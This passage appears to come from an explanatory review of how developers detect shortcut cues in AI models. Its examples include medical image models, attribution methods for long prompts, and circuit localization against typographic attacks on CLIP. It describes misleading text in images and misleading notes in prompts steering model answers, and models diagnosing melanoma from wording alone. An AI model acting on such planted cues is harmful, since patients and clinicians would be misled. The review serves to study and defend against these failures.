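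The results for erased lesions are harder to interpret because some erasures were incomplete. Specialists examined 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time on the 20 that the specialists accepted as free of it, so leftover traces can't be the whole explanation.

The question alone didn't produce these reports either. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the image with plain grey, all nine models asked for a better one. But in *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), the slightly older models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often diagnosed a disease from a description of the patient with no image attached. In nearly every response, Claude Opus 4.7 told a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole" that he had melanoma, but it stopped doing so when the wording changed to "skin lesion". The newer models may be better at noticing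 a missing image, but the grey-image test also gave them an explicit option to ask for another.

Gurram and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training a small open model on erased and control images. It then reported only 9.6% of erased lesions. But it did no better than before on unedited pairs of colonoscopy images, with and without a polyp, so a developer who tested it only on edited images would have overestimated the improvement. A later version that was also trained on unedited images did much better on such pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

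### Attributing free text to a long prompt

Organisation E could rank the words of a 40-word post and check the result by reading the post. Current models accept much longer inputs, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026). *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method takes about 1.2 seconds for an input of 2,048 tokens and scales poorly to longer ones. Dividing the input into overlapping sections nearly halves the time, with some loss of accuracy.

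Developers can't check the training data for every possible cue, as G-AUDIT does for images with recorded attributes. OLMo 2 had been trained on 3 trillion tokens before Shaib and colleagues began their experiment. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 17,000 years to read that much.

Free text also makes attribution harder, because each token a model writes depends on those it has already written. If a misleading note shapes the model's reasoning and that reasoning determines the diagnosis, attributions for the diagnosis may highlight the reasoning and give the note little weight.

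*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by following influence back through the generated text to the prompt. Write $a_{t,p}$ for the direct influence of prompt token $p$ on output token $t$, and $a_{t,s}$ for the influence of an earlier output token $s$. The total influence of $p$ on $t$ is then

$$Y_{t,p} = a_{t,p} + \sum_{s<t} a_{t,s}\, Y_{s,p}.$$

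Suppose a prompt contains a note and the patient's age, and the model writes one word of reasoning followed by a diagnosis. Of the influence on the reasoning, 90% comes from the note and 10% from the age. Of the direct influence on the diagnosis, 80% comes from the reasoning and 10% from each part of the prompt. If we count only direct influence, the note and the age seem equally important. Adding their indirect influence through the reasoning gives the note 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the age 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

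The result is only as good as the individual attributions, which have the weaknesses found in the controlled tests.

Some evidence suggests that token attributions can expose an unwanted cue in a language model. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use gradients to measure how each input token affects the score of a chosen next token, the probabilities of all possible next tokens, or the model's uncertainty. They report that their case studies revealed implicit political biases. A developer would still need paired tests on many prompts to find out how often such a bias changes an answer.

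### Tracing a cue inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the parts that carry a cue. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) does this for CLIP, the general image model misled by logos on photographs of trucks. Many vision-language models use CLIP to turn a picture into numbers for the language model to process. Irrelevant writing in a picture can shift those numbers towards the meaning of the words and away from what the picture shows.

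The study searched for the circuit responsible, the set of internal components that together carry this information, and found specific components that respond disproportionately to text. Intervening on them, without retraining, made CLIP substantially better at classifying objects in pictures with misleading words. It also improved several vision-language models' answers to questions about such pictures.

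This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because changing the components changed the behaviour. But the researchers located a shortcut they already knew about, text in pictures, and did not discover a new one. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which wasn't available for the three commercial models in the *Cancers* study. Some text matters, such as the name on a medicine bottle, so a developer would need to check that suppressing these components doesn't make the model ignore useful text.

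Companies that only have access to a model's answers can run paired tests on whole passages. For a prompt made up of 20 documents, removing each in turn takes 20 extra runs, whereas removing single tokens could take hundreds of thousands. But if two documents contain the same false statement, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and testing every pair would take another 190 runs. Reversing the meaning of a passage, as Lee and colleagues did with their notes, also shows whether the model follows the text even when the image contradicts it.
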